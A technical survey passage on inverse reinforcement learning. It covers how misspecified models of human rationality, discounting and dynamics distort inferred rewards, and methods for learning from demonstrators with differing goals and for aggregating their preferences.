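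Varying the delay can separate some of these explanations. Suppose someone chooses between nothing and a payoff, and her log-odds of taking the payoff are 2 when it is immediate and 1.8 when it comes one step later. She may have a discount factor of 0.9, or she may think there is a 10% chance that a delayed payoff never arrives. If we delay the payoff by two steps, her log-odds should fall to 1.62 if she is discounting, but stay at 1.8 if she has a fixed 10% doubt. But if she thinks there is a 10% risk of losing the payoff at every step, then at every delay she will choose like someone with a discount factor of 0.9. To distinguish these two, we would have to change the risk or ask her about it.

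Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1/9 predicts 1.8 after one step and 1.64 after two, so it is hard to distinguish from a discount factor of 0.9 at short delays. After ten steps, hyperbolic discounting predicts 0.95 and the discount factor predicts 0.70, so they would be much easier to tell apart.

The distinction matters to economists because they want to predict what people will do when a policy changes. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little for past data to show directly what a cut would do, so researchers inferred people's preferences and simulated the alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most people better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A model that mistook impatience for a dislike of new cars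 might have fitted the same data but predicted different effects.

Machine learning researchers usually aim to produce an agent that acts well. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes people prefer, and improved route quality by 16–24%. Kim, Jeong and colleagues note that in this work, a model that planned ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one with no limit on how far it planned. If the aim is an agent that acts well, it may not matter much whether travellers are short-sighted or prefer the routes a short-sighted person would choose.

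### When a bias reveals more

A bias can even help the learner, if the learner knows what it is. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of bias, including random choice, optimism, an illusion of control, and several forms of short-sightedness. Each bias changes one part of the calculation a rational person would use to find the value of an action. The learner had a correct model of the bias and chose among 64 possible rewards in small random problems.

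For seven of the eight kinds of bias that Chan and colleagues studied, at least one strength of the bias made the true reward easier to identify than perfectly rational behaviour did. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses. The result doesn't mean that biased people are usually more informative, because it compares only the best strength of each bias with full rationality. Very strong biases often made inference worse.

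The explanation is that a biased person's behaviour may vary more with what she wants. In one of their grids, a rational person detours around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted person goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1. The learner can therefore infer something about the smaller reward from her choice, but not from the rational person's.

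Random choice can also help, because a Boltzmann-rational person's mistakes show how close her options are in value. Chan and colleagues prove that in extreme cases, an observer can identify the reward exactly from a Boltzmann policy but learn nothing about it from a rational one.

The same pattern appeared in a driving simulator with four possible rewards, where the learner inferred the reward better when the simulated driver planned fewer steps ahead. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the learner typically gave the true reward a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. This rose to 44% with five steps and 50% with three. The driver who looked further ahead merged between two cars whatever her preferences, while a short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake.

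Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that robots can learn more from them. Their study had no human participants, so it isn't clear that people could do this consistently. The learner would also need to know how short-sighted people were being, because with the wrong model it can do worse than it would with no demonstrations.

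## How wrong is the inferred reward when the model of the person is slightly wrong?

Suppose someone takes a reward of 5 now instead of 10 in two steps. Her discount factor is 0.7, so the later reward is worth 0.7² × 10 = 4.9 to her. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the later reward is at most about 6.2, because 0.9² = 0.81 times that reward can't exceed 5.

A smaller error distorts the limit less. An observer who assumes 0.71 puts the limit at 9.9, which still narrowly rules out the true value. However, the distortion grows with the delay. If the later reward came after ten steps, the observer who assumes 0.9 would put the limit at 14 when it should be 177.

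Every behavioural model is wrong to some degree. In theory, a nearly correct model doesn't always lead to a nearly correct reward, but in the experiments so far it usually has.

### How far apart are two rewards?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines when a model is robust. Let f be the learner's model of how a person turns a reward into a policy, and let g be how she actually does it. If her true reward is R*, the learner sees the policy g(R*) and, with unlimited data, infers a reward R for which f(R) = g(R*). The model f is robust to this mismatch if R is always close enough to R*. The definition also requires that the inferred reward would be close enough if f were correct, and that g never produces a policy that f can't produce from any reward.

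In 2023, Skalse and Abate counted two rewards as close enough if both lead to the same best policies or, on a stricter test, if both rank all policies in the same order. These tests don't distinguish small errors from large ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they therefore require the distance between the inferred reward R and the true reward R* to be at most some number ε.

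Subtracting one reward from the other is a poor way to measure that distance. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but affects no decisions, while clearance weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are almost equal but lead to opposite decisions. Skalse and Abate use a STARC metric instead, which works as follows:

1. Take all the rewards that differ from the original only by potential shaping or S′-redistribution, the two changes from earlier that never affect how policies rank. Keep the one whose numbers have the smallest sum of squares.
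2. Scale it to length 1.
3. Do the same for the other reward, then halve the ordinary distance between the two results.

This gives the scale used earlier, from 0 for rewards that rank all policies identically to 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. In a problem with many states, two rewards picked at random are usually about 0.71 apart, because after scaling they are nearly at right angles. For a single repeated choice, step 1 just subtracts the average. The rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) have the same best option but are 0.82 apart, because they differ strongly on the other two.

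The distance also limits how much a learner can lose by trusting the wrong reward. The largest possible loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. Because of the lower bound, a large distance always means that some decision would go badly.

### What the standard models tolerate

If two routes are equally good and the demonstrator takes only one of them out of habit, a learner that assumes optimal behaviour infers that the other is worse. Skalse and Abate prove that this model of behaviour isn't robust to any misspecification, even if the learner needs to find only the best policies. If the inferred reward must be within a small STARC distance ε of the true reward, the model fails even when the person really is optimal, because rewards that are 0.82 apart can predict the same behaviour.

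The Boltzmann model is far more robust. It leads the learner to the best policies whenever the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often in every state. If she takes her best option on 50% of trips, her second best on 20% and her worst on 30%, the learner will rank the last two in the wrong order but still identify the best. The demonstrator who managed the wide route on only 40% of trips doesn't meet the condition, so the learner gets her preference backwards.

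If the learner needs the full ranking of policies, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β. If the inferred reward can be up to ε away from the person's true reward, the model also works for people who act exactly as a Boltzmann-rational person would with a reward within ε of theirs.

A learner that assumes maximum causal entropy also gets the full ranking of policies right only if its model of the person is correct except for the weight on entropy, which plays the role of 1/β. It can also get the best policies wrong in cases where a learner using the Boltzmann model wouldn't. In the earlier example, path 3 splits off at the first junction, and paths 1 and 2 divide later. Suppose path 3 is worse than the others by 0.5, with β = 1 and no discounting. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it 38% of the time. Maximum causal entropy gives the other branch extra probability because it leads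 to two paths, so a learner using that model expects the person to take path 3 only 33% of the time if all three paths are equally good. Seeing the person take it 38% of the time, the learner infers that path 3 is better than the others by 0.19.

A wrong β is harmless for ranking because it only rescales the reward, as long as the same β applies to every feature.

### Small changes in behaviour

A model might also be slightly wrong because the probabilities it predicts are close to correct everywhere but not exact. A learner that estimates the demonstrator's policy from a finite sample will have errors of this kind, however many demonstrations she is willing to give.

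Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, can guarantee a distance below 1 after such a change, no matter how small the change is. This is because people can be nearly indifferent. Someone with a clearance weight of 0.01 takes the wide route on 50.25% of trips, and someone with a weight of −0.01 takes it on 49.75%. Their rewards are the maximum distance apart even though they behave almost identically.

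This example isn't very worrying, because a person who cares so little about clearance also loses little if the learner gets it wrong. We could exclude such people by requiring every reward to have some minimum size, but Skalse and Abate show that this doesn't work if the learner allows all rewards of a given size. Adding the same large potential shaping to both rewards makes them both large, but the shaping cancels out and leaves behaviour unchanged. The requirement does work for a learner that considers only clearance weights. If the weight must be at least 0.5 in either direction, the two people take the wide route on 62% and 38% of trips, and a learner can easily tell them apart.

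### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that the inferred reward may not lead to similar policies even if the learner's discount factor and transition probabilities are nearly right. They had presumed in 2023 that it would. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, none of the three standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one, unless actions make no difference to what happens next.

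The cause is the same near-cancellation that earlier let a small change in γ switch the route. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.89 can borrow 90 now and repay 100 one step later, which is worth 1 to her. An observer who assumes 0.9 thinks the loan breaks even, and infers from how often she accepts it that borrowing itself is worth 1 to her. If the loan is ten times as large, the same error of 0.01 makes the observer infer a liking for borrowing of 10, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. The error in the inferred reward depends on the size of the gains and losses that nearly cancel, and the theorem allows these to be arbitrarily large.

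Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the transition probabilities, even for one action in one state, also makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. They illustrate a large error with a grid whose floor is slippery, so someone who tries to step right moves straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. Suppose she dislikes moving straight right (−1) but likes both diagonals (2 each). Trying to step right earns her 1 on average, so she does it often. A learner whose model leaves out the slipping will infer that she likes moving straight right.

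These theorems may not hold if the learner considers only a limited set of rewards. For example, if only one move earns a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so an error in it doesn't change them. But limiting the set helps only if it includes the person's true reward.

### When the error stays in proportion

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they begin with a negative result. They show that for any continuous range of actions, any model and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose true reward is far from the inferred one.

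In an example from Hong and colleagues, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and one unknown parameter determines whether the person prefers low or high numbers. The demonstrator prefers low numbers but hugely overvalues a tiny interval next to 1. The learner sees one action at 1 and wrongly infers that she prefers high numbers. The interval is so narrow that her overall behaviour barely differs from the learner's model of her. She would almost never act in that interval, though, so a learner is very unlikely to see this demonstration. They argue that such cases are unlikely in practice.

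Their main result is that the error stays in proportion under a condition called strong log-concavity. It requires the log-probability of each action, plotted against the reward weights, to curve downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. Let D be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the learner's model under her true reward. This measures how much worse the model predicts her actions than her real policy would. If w̃ is the inferred reward and w* the true one, then on average

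‖w̃ − w*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

With unlimited data, we can score each reward by the average log-probability that the learner's model gives to her actions. The true reward scores D below the best possible score, and the learner's chosen reward scores at least as well as the true one, so their scores differ by at most D. If the true reward is at a distance d from the learner's choice, the curvature means that it scores at least (c/2)d² worse, so (c/2)d² is at most D.

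In the two-route example, suppose the demonstrator's true weight is 1.39 and her β is 0.8, but the learner assumes β is 1. She takes the wide route on 75% of trips, where the model predicts 80%, so D is 0.0068. If weights can range from −2 to 2, c is about 0.09 and the bound limits the error in the inferred weight to 0.39. The learner infers 1.11, which is off by 0.28. Because the bound is on the squared distance, making D a hundred times smaller makes the limit on the error only ten times smaller.

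The bound is much weaker for people who are nearly certain to choose one option, because changing their weights hardly changes their behaviour. If weights can reach 10, c falls below 0.00005 and the bound is useless. Ordinary behaviour can also violate the condition, which roughly requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward grows, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3 by 3 grid where moving up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

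They also show that D grows at most in proportion to errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. For the discount factor, the bound is

D ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, γ* is the person's discount factor and γ̃ is the learner's. This is a loose limit. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it allows D to be as high as 3.6. Predicting a coin toss for someone who always takes the wide route gives a D of only 0.69.

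### What the experiments found

Hong and colleagues tested several errors in the model of the person. On small grids, the learner had to infer the goal's value from simulated demonstrators who underestimated how often they would slip or were too impatient. In a version of Lunar Lander, it had to infer the landing pad's position from demonstrators who misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning to fly. In each case, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

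The researchers also collected landings from 10 people, who didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these people and treated it as the true human behaviour. The learner's model was a mixture of this policy and a near-optimal one. As the share of the human policy increased, the error in the inferred position fell, and there was no sign that a small model error could cause a large reward error.

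This is encouraging, but the test favoured the learner. Its model of the person moved straight towards the truth, whereas an improvement in practice might correct one bias and leave another untouched. The learner also had to infer only one number.

In experiments, larger errors in the model of the person do seriously distort the inferred reward. Chan and colleagues compared a learner given each simulated person's bias with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. The wrong assumption harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one grid, a short-sighted person went to a nearby reward because she couldn't see as far as a better one, and the Boltzmann learner inferred that the nearby reward was almost as good.

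### Why the theorems and experiments disagree

A model fails Skalse and Abate's test if there is one bad pair of rewards, however unusual that pair is. Hong and colleagues tested a few ordinary situations, in which the learner couldn't represent such unusual rewards. On the grids, the learner searched 64 possible values for the goal, and none included a large bonus that a later penalty would cancel. Hong and colleagues' bound also assumes that exactly one reward fits the data best, which excludes the ambiguity that remains even under a correct model. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the ordinary distance between rewards, which can be small even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders.

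Neither approach shows how often a realistic learner would fail. Experiments with one unknown number provide little evidence about a neural network that can represent almost any reward, including ones with large cancelling parts. As a compromise, Skalse and Abate suggest specifying a set of likely rewards. If the person's reward has a 95% chance of being in the set, the learner always picks a reward from the set when it can, and the model is robust within the set, then the inferred reward has at least a 95% chance of being close enough. Somebody still has to choose the set, and people with unusual goals are the most likely to have rewards outside it.

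Even a small error in the inferred reward can make a learner perform much worse in some new environments, so Hong and colleagues don't try to bound how well it will perform in a new environment.

### Demonstrations from a worse machine

Some methods aim to limit the damage from wrong transition probabilities. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) consider a learner whose environment differs slightly from the demonstrator's, for example because the demonstrator uses an older robot arm. The learner doesn't know how that arm behaves, and it uses maximum causal entropy to match how often the demonstrator visits each state.

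They compare this learner with one that gets demonstrations from its own environment. The mismatch changes the total reward by at most

γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²,

where d is the largest difference between the two sets of transition probabilities for any state and action, added up over the possible next states. The loss therefore can't suddenly become large when the mismatch is tiny. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because Viano and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state, and they measure lost reward instead of the distance between rewards.

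One of their examples fits the coffee task. Suppose the demonstrator's arm drops the cup on 10% of trips, whatever she does, and the learner's arm never does. A safe cup earns 1 at every later step and a broken one −1. With γ = 0.9, the learner could earn 9 by always carrying the cup safely. But to match the demonstrator, it has to drop the cup deliberately on 10% of trips, and it earns only 7.2. (The general bound allows a loss of 18 here, ten times the real one.)

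Their robust method adds an imaginary opponent that takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst available move. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Work out how often the learner and opponent together visit each state.
2. Adjust the reward to bring these visits closer to the demonstrator's.
3. Find the learner's best policy and the opponent's most harmful one under the new reward.

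After training, the learner acts without the opponent. With α = 0.9 in the coffee example, the opponent accounts for all the broken cups, so the learner never drops one and earns the full 9.

On several simulated grids, the standard method did worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust method stayed close to a learner that knew the true reward. The robust method did slightly worse than the standard one when the demonstrator's environment had little noise, because it guarded against problems that didn't occur. Viano and colleagues tried four values of α and showed the best for each case, which a user couldn't identify without knowing the true reward. They recommend setting 1 − α to about half the estimated mismatch. If 1 − α is too small, performance still falls as the mismatch grows, and if it is too large, performance suffers slightly.

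The method also assumes that the machine caused the failures. If the demonstrator broke a tenth of the cups on purpose, the learner would attribute those breakages to the opponent too.

### Keeping a distribution over rewards

A learner can also keep a probability for each possible reward, as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. These probabilities show how much uncertainty the data leave, but only if the model of the person is correct. Suppose the person from the start of this section makes the same choice 10,000 times, with β = 1, and takes the 5 52.5% of the time. A Bayesian learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will be almost certain that the later reward is worth close to 6.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.025. The true value is 10, some 160 standard deviations away.

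The learner does better if it also spreads its belief over different models of the person. If it initially considers discount factors of 0.7 and 0.9 equally likely, and all values of the later reward equally likely, it ends up with a 62% probability that the reward is worth about 10 and a 38% probability that it is worth about 6.05. More choices of the same kind won't determine which value is right, but the remaining uncertainty shows that the learner needs to vary the delay or ask her. The learner can also make better decisions in the meantime. If somebody offers her a choice between that reward and a reward of 7, both available immediately, the learner correctly picks the first because its average estimate is 8.5. A learner that trusts the 6.05 estimate would take the 7, which is worth 3 less to her.

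This works only if one of the models is close to the truth. A learner that considered only 0.9 and 0.95 would still be confident that the later reward is worth far less than 10. Hong and colleagues also cite Owhadi and colleagues (2015), who showed that two very similar models can lead to opposite Bayesian conclusions, and Sprungk (2020), who showed that the conclusions are stable when similarity is measured differently.

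## What should be inferred when demonstrators want different things?

Suppose the arm has to carry the cup past a vase in the middle of the table. Half the demonstrators always pass it on the left and the other half on the right. Everyone has a strong preference, but the pooled demonstrations contain equal numbers of left and right trips. A learner that fits a single Boltzmann reward to them gives the left side a weight of zero and infers that nobody prefers either side.

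If 70% of people go left, the fitted weight is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. This weight describes a person who mildly prefers the left and goes right on three trips in ten, although nobody in the group behaves that way. If the routes are otherwise equal, a learner that plans with this weight goes left every time, as a majority vote would. If the left route carries a penalty of 1 for extra electricity, the learner switches to the right because 1 exceeds 0.85, even though most people might have thought the extra electricity trivial.

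Collecting more trips of the same kind only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. It helps to know which trips were made by the same person. An indifferent person has a 1 in 512 chance of passing on the same side ten times in a row, so if everyone does it, indifference is hardly credible. But if each person makes only one trip past one vase, no method can distinguish strong opposing preferences from indifference, because both produce the same data.

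### Sorting demonstrations by goal

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, assume that there are at most K different goals and that each trajectory follows one of them. Nobody has labelled which. Their method uses expectation maximisation (EM), a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is missing. It starts with random reward weights and a random share ρⱼ for each group j, then repeats three steps:

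1. Compute the probability that trajectory i belongs to group j, zᵢⱼ = ρⱼ Π πⱼ(a | s) / Zᵢ. Here πⱼ is the Boltzmann policy for the group's reward, the product covers every action in the trajectory, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities sum to 1.
2. Set each group's share to the average of its probabilities.
3. Refit each group's reward to all the trajectories, counting trajectory i in proportion to zᵢⱼ.

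Suppose each trip passes five vases, and half the trips go left at all five while the rest go right at all five. The learner's initial estimate is that group 1 goes left 60% of the time and group 2 goes left 40%. The odds that an all-left trip belongs to group 1 are then 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. After refitting, group 1 goes left 88% of the time, and in the next round the odds exceed 25,000 to 1. If the initial estimate had been the same for both groups, the method would never have separated them.

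To help someone new, the learner observes one of her trajectories, estimates the probability that she belongs to each group, and plans for the average of the groups' rewards, weighted by those probabilities. Before she acts, the average of "likes left" and "likes right" is zero, as it was with pooling, but after one trip past five vases it no longer is.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with 12 trajectories, five from an expert who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. Although they allowed five groups, the method sorted the trajectories correctly, and the groups contained only two distinct policies. In a driving simulator, one person imitated four drivers with different goals. When the learner had to continue in the style of one of these drivers, grouping worked much better than pooling all the recordings or using only the new recording.

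### How many goals are there?

One way to avoid having to choose K is to infer a separate reward for every demonstration and link the rewards through a common prior, as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) did in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*. But a single trajectory may contain too little information to infer a reward reliably.

Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, let the data determine the number of groups. Their prior, a Dirichlet process, gives a trajectory a chance of joining each existing group in proportion to the number of other trajectories in it, and a chance of starting a new group in proportion to a constant α. If nine other trajectories form groups of six and three, and α = 1, the chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. The learner then samples possible groupings:

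1. For each trajectory, propose a group by this rule. If the group is new, draw a reward for it from the prior.
2. Accept or reject the move as PolicyWalk, the earlier sampling method, does, by comparing how well the two groups' rewards explain the trajectory.
3. For each group, propose a change to the reward, mostly in the direction that raises its posterior probability, and accept or reject it by a similar rule.
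4. Repeat many times, and keep the groupings and rewards as samples.

Choi and Kim compared this with EM on a simulated highway, using three driving styles and three trajectories for each. The second column shows the value lost, under the driver's true reward, by planning a policy with the inferred reward.

| Method | Average value lost | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each trajectory | 0.52 | – |
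| EM, at most 3 groups | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| EM, at most 6 groups | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Choi and Kim, uniform prior | 0.35 | 3.3 |

EM did worst when it was given the right number of groups, because it often merged two driving styles and then failed to separate them. Merging drivers with different goals gave much worse results than not grouping them at all.

In a second test, on a version of *Mario Bros*, the method sorted 12 recordings from four players into five groups. It put one of the coin collector's recordings with the expert's, and split the recordings of a player who liked killing enemies into two groups with similar rewards. That split may not be a mistake, because people's tastes can vary by degrees. When they do, there is no true number of groups, and the number the method finds depends partly on α.

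*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that most methods for multiple intentions can handle only discrete states. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with continuous states. They train a network to place similar trajectories close together, group the trajectories, and only then infer a reward for each group. An existing method that needs the number of groups in advance sorted a hopping robot's three behaviours perfectly when told to find three groups, but it scored 0.36 with six groups and 0.13 with twelve, where 1 is a perfect match.

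The new method doesn't need that number, but it can split a single goal in two. On a simulated robot arm with six true behaviours, it found twelve groups because the arm could do each task with its elbow up or down. The true reward depended only on the fingertip's position. Mone and colleagues consider the finer division an advantage because it lets a user choose the elbow position. But a reward from one group was a worse estimate of what the demonstrators wanted than a combination of the elbow-up and elbow-down rewards. The single-group reward scored 0.71 and the combination 0.54, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match to the true reward.

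### One task, several styles

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, separate the goal from the way people pursue it. They write the reward of people with style i as

Rᵢ(s, a) = R₀(s, a) + αᵢSᵢ(s, a),

where R₀ is a task reward that everyone shares, Sᵢ is the reward for the style, and αᵢ sets how much the style counts. They build on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward network and a policy against each other. The network learns to score the demonstrations above the policy's behaviour, and the policy learns to earn a higher score. For each style in turn, the learner does the following:

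1. Run the current policy for that style.
2. Adjust R₀ and Sᵢ so that their sum scores the style's demonstrations above the policy's trajectories, with a penalty for making Sᵢ large.
3. Improve the policy under the new reward.

Only the style rewards are penalized, so putting anything that everyone wants into the task reward, R₀, reduces the penalty. Suppose all the demonstrators keep the cup upright, and half prefer the left side as strongly as the others prefer the right. Uprightness then goes into the task reward and the side preferences go into the style rewards. If everyone preferred the left, that preference would go into the task reward too, even if it had nothing to do with the task.

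Chen and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, using 20 styles of balancing a pole and two styles of moving forward (hopping and crawling). The inferred task reward correlated with the true one at 0.998 for the pole and 0.943 for forward movement, compared with 0.51 and 0.89 for a single reward fitted to all the styles together. They also had 10 people guide a robot arm through three table-tennis strokes. The robot learned all three and returned 90% of balls with its best stroke. Because the players' true rewards were unknown, this test shows that the robot could imitate the strokes, but not whether the method separated task from style correctly.

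The method needs a style label for each demonstration, although Chen and colleagues suggest combining it with a method that infers them. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) makes a related split without labels. It groups the demonstrators while learning both the hard constraints they all share, such as never touching the vase, and their personal weights for everything else.

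### Different goals or different skill?

A group of unskilled demonstrators can look like a group with different goals. Suppose everyone gives a weight of 2 to clearance from the laptop and 1 to uprightness, but novices are a quarter as reliable as experts. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, like Choi and Kim, use the same rationality coefficient for everyone. If that coefficient is 1, their models would fit weights of 2 and 1 to the experts and 0.5 and 0.25 to the novices, so the novices would seem to care little about either.

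In this case, the novices' weights are in the same ratio as the experts', which is a clue that both groups want the same thing. The clue disappears if the novices find one feature especially hard. If they usually pass too close by mistake, like the earlier demonstrator who misjudged the arm's reach, the learner gives them a negative clearance weight and infers that one group of people likes to carry coffee near laptops.

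Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that everyone is nearly optimal at the shared task. They also suggest that a personal addition to the reward might represent a person's shortcomings, so their model can store a novice's bad habit as her style. A robot that reproduced that style would tilt her coffee because she used to tilt it. Methods that estimate skill, like Beliaev and Pedarsani's, instead assume that everyone has the same goal, so they can treat a real difference in goals as a bias.

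The same demonstrations can fit either a difference in goals or a difference in skill, so the learner needs other evidence to tell them apart. It could give everyone a task with a known goal and see who does badly. It could also watch people as they practice, since novices who share the experts' goal should come to behave more like them.

### A small test of mixed demonstrations

Koev (2024) studied what happens without any grouping in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Conflict in the World of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. He trained simulated demonstrators on conflicting rewards, mixed their demonstrations in different proportions, and gave the mixtures to a standard adversarial learner.

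The results depended on the task. In a version of Lunar Lander, the demonstrators differed in how they used the main and side engines, and Koev, Cavalcante Siebert and Mone report that the learner averaged the two rewards. However, the average followed the proportions of the mixture only loosely. As the mixture went from 90:10 to 25:75, use of the side engines rose from 14 to 48 and then 54, before falling to 38. In a game about collecting gems and gold, the learner pursued only one of the two. It scored 1.0 with three of the four mixtures and 0.8 with the other, compared with 1.8 for a learner with consistent demonstrations. Pooling demonstrations can therefore produce a compromise or arbitrarily favor one goal, and the proportions alone don't determine which.

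Koev and colleagues also mixed in demonstrators whose reward was the exact opposite of the true one. The learner was unharmed when they made up 10% of the mixture, but it failed at the two larger shares tested. In a simple choice between two routes, opposite demonstrators would have to make up half the total before the fitted weight changed sign, so the neural networks may have failed at a smaller share than the formula suggests. This is small-scale evidence from simulated demonstrators, and the published results list only one run per mixture.

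### Keeping several values apart

Another approach is to keep the reward as a list of numbers, one for each objective. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, study how to learn this list from comparisons. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. They use the same formula for comparisons as T-REX, scoring each policy by the weighted sum of its totals on the objectives. They argue that the number of comparisons needed to find the weights to within ε grows as d log(1/δ)/ε², where d is the number of objectives and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Doubling the number of objectives therefore about doubles the comparisons needed, and halving ε quadruples them. They also sketch a proof that no method can scale better with d and ε.

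However, they assume that a single set of weights governs all the comparisons. If the comparisons come from people who prefer opposite sides of the vase, the fitted reward has the same problem as any other pooled reward. The theory is more useful for one person at a time, or for a group whose members the learner can tell apart.

Weighted sums can also miss compromises. Suppose two colleagues score three routes, giving the first 10 and 0, the second 0 and 10, and the third 4 each. Neither of the other routes is better for both colleagues than the third, but a weighted sum never selects it, because if the weights add up to 1, one of the first two routes always scores at least 5. Tossing a coin between the first two gives each colleague 5 on average, but on each trip one of them gets nothing.

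*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem in two. The learner first works out each value's grounding, which is what the value means in practice, for example how far a route serves safety. It then infers each person's value system, which is the set of weights that person gives the values. Two people can agree about which route is safer but disagree about how much safety matters.

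Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on a simulated firefighting task and on route choice in a road network inspired by Shanghai's. In the firefighting task, the main difficulty was learning the groundings. On the roads, correlations between the values made it harder to infer a driver's weights. If the safer roads are usually the faster ones, it is hard to tell from a driver's routes which of the two she cares about. The researchers describe combining different people's value systems as a separate step, after estimating them.

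### An inference or a choice?

Researchers disagree about what a combined reward is. Some treat it as an estimate, and disagreement between people as mostly error. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) describes this as the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which treats people's comparisons as noisy observations of how much better one answer is than another.

There are good arguments for this view. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging correctly which of two routes is safer, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (2014) draws on a tradition that treats voting rules as statistical estimators. A reward model can also score answers that nobody has compared, whereas an ordinary vote only picks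 a winner from a fixed list. And if a robot is about to serve one person whose group is unknown, averaging the groups' rewards, weighted by the probability that she belongs to each group, is a decision under uncertainty about what she wants.

The opposing view is that when people really want different things, there is no common truth to estimate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues that reward modelling then "becomes a form of preference aggregation" and settles trade-offs between people without showing how. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the pooled model as a hidden social welfare function (a rule for weighing one person's interests against another's) and adds that the model contains no theory of whose preferences count.

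The vase example shows this hidden rule at work. Suppose 60% of people have a weight of 2 on the left side and 40% have a weight of −10. The average weight is −2.8, which favours the right. But the pooled fit is about +0.11, which favours the left, because people who hate the left can't do more than go right every time. Now suppose the majority barely care, with a weight of 0.5, and the minority's weight is −4. The pooled fit is −0.49, so the learner favours the right even though most people prefer the left. The learner therefore follows neither a majority vote nor the average strength of preference. It also gives more influence to people who supply more demonstrations or whose demonstrations are less noisy.

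People who understand how the robot combines demonstrations can exploit it. If one person wants a clearance of 6, another demonstrates 4, and the robot uses the average, the first person can get 6 by demonstrating 8.

Pooled models sometimes treat disagreement as a strong preference. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined reward models for language models on pairs of answers that people disagreed about. The models favoured one answer about as strongly as they did when people agreed, even after training on every individual label. A model that fit the pooled labels accurately would have shown only a small difference between the disputed answers.

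Part of this dispute is empirical. If the same person gives different answers on different days, or people agree once they have the same information, error is a good explanation. But if each person is consistent and they still disagree, more data won't settle which way the robot should go. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) similarly argues for treating data labellers as voters, which acknowledges that their judgements are subjective.

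The purpose of the reward also matters. Predicting what one user wants is inference, even with a reward averaged over groups. But when the same action affects several people, combining their rewards means choosing how much each person counts, and that choice should be made openly. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) separates these tasks by describing each person with individual weights on a small set of shared reward functions, then combining people's rankings with an explicit voting rule.

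Inferring each person's goals before combining them takes more data from each person, and someone still has to decide whom to ask and which rule to use. A rule that adds up strengths of preference needs a common scale. Demonstrations can't supply one, because a person with twice the fitted weight may be twice as reliable rather than care twice as much. Voting on rankings avoids that problem but ignores how much people care.

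### When one person is inconsistent

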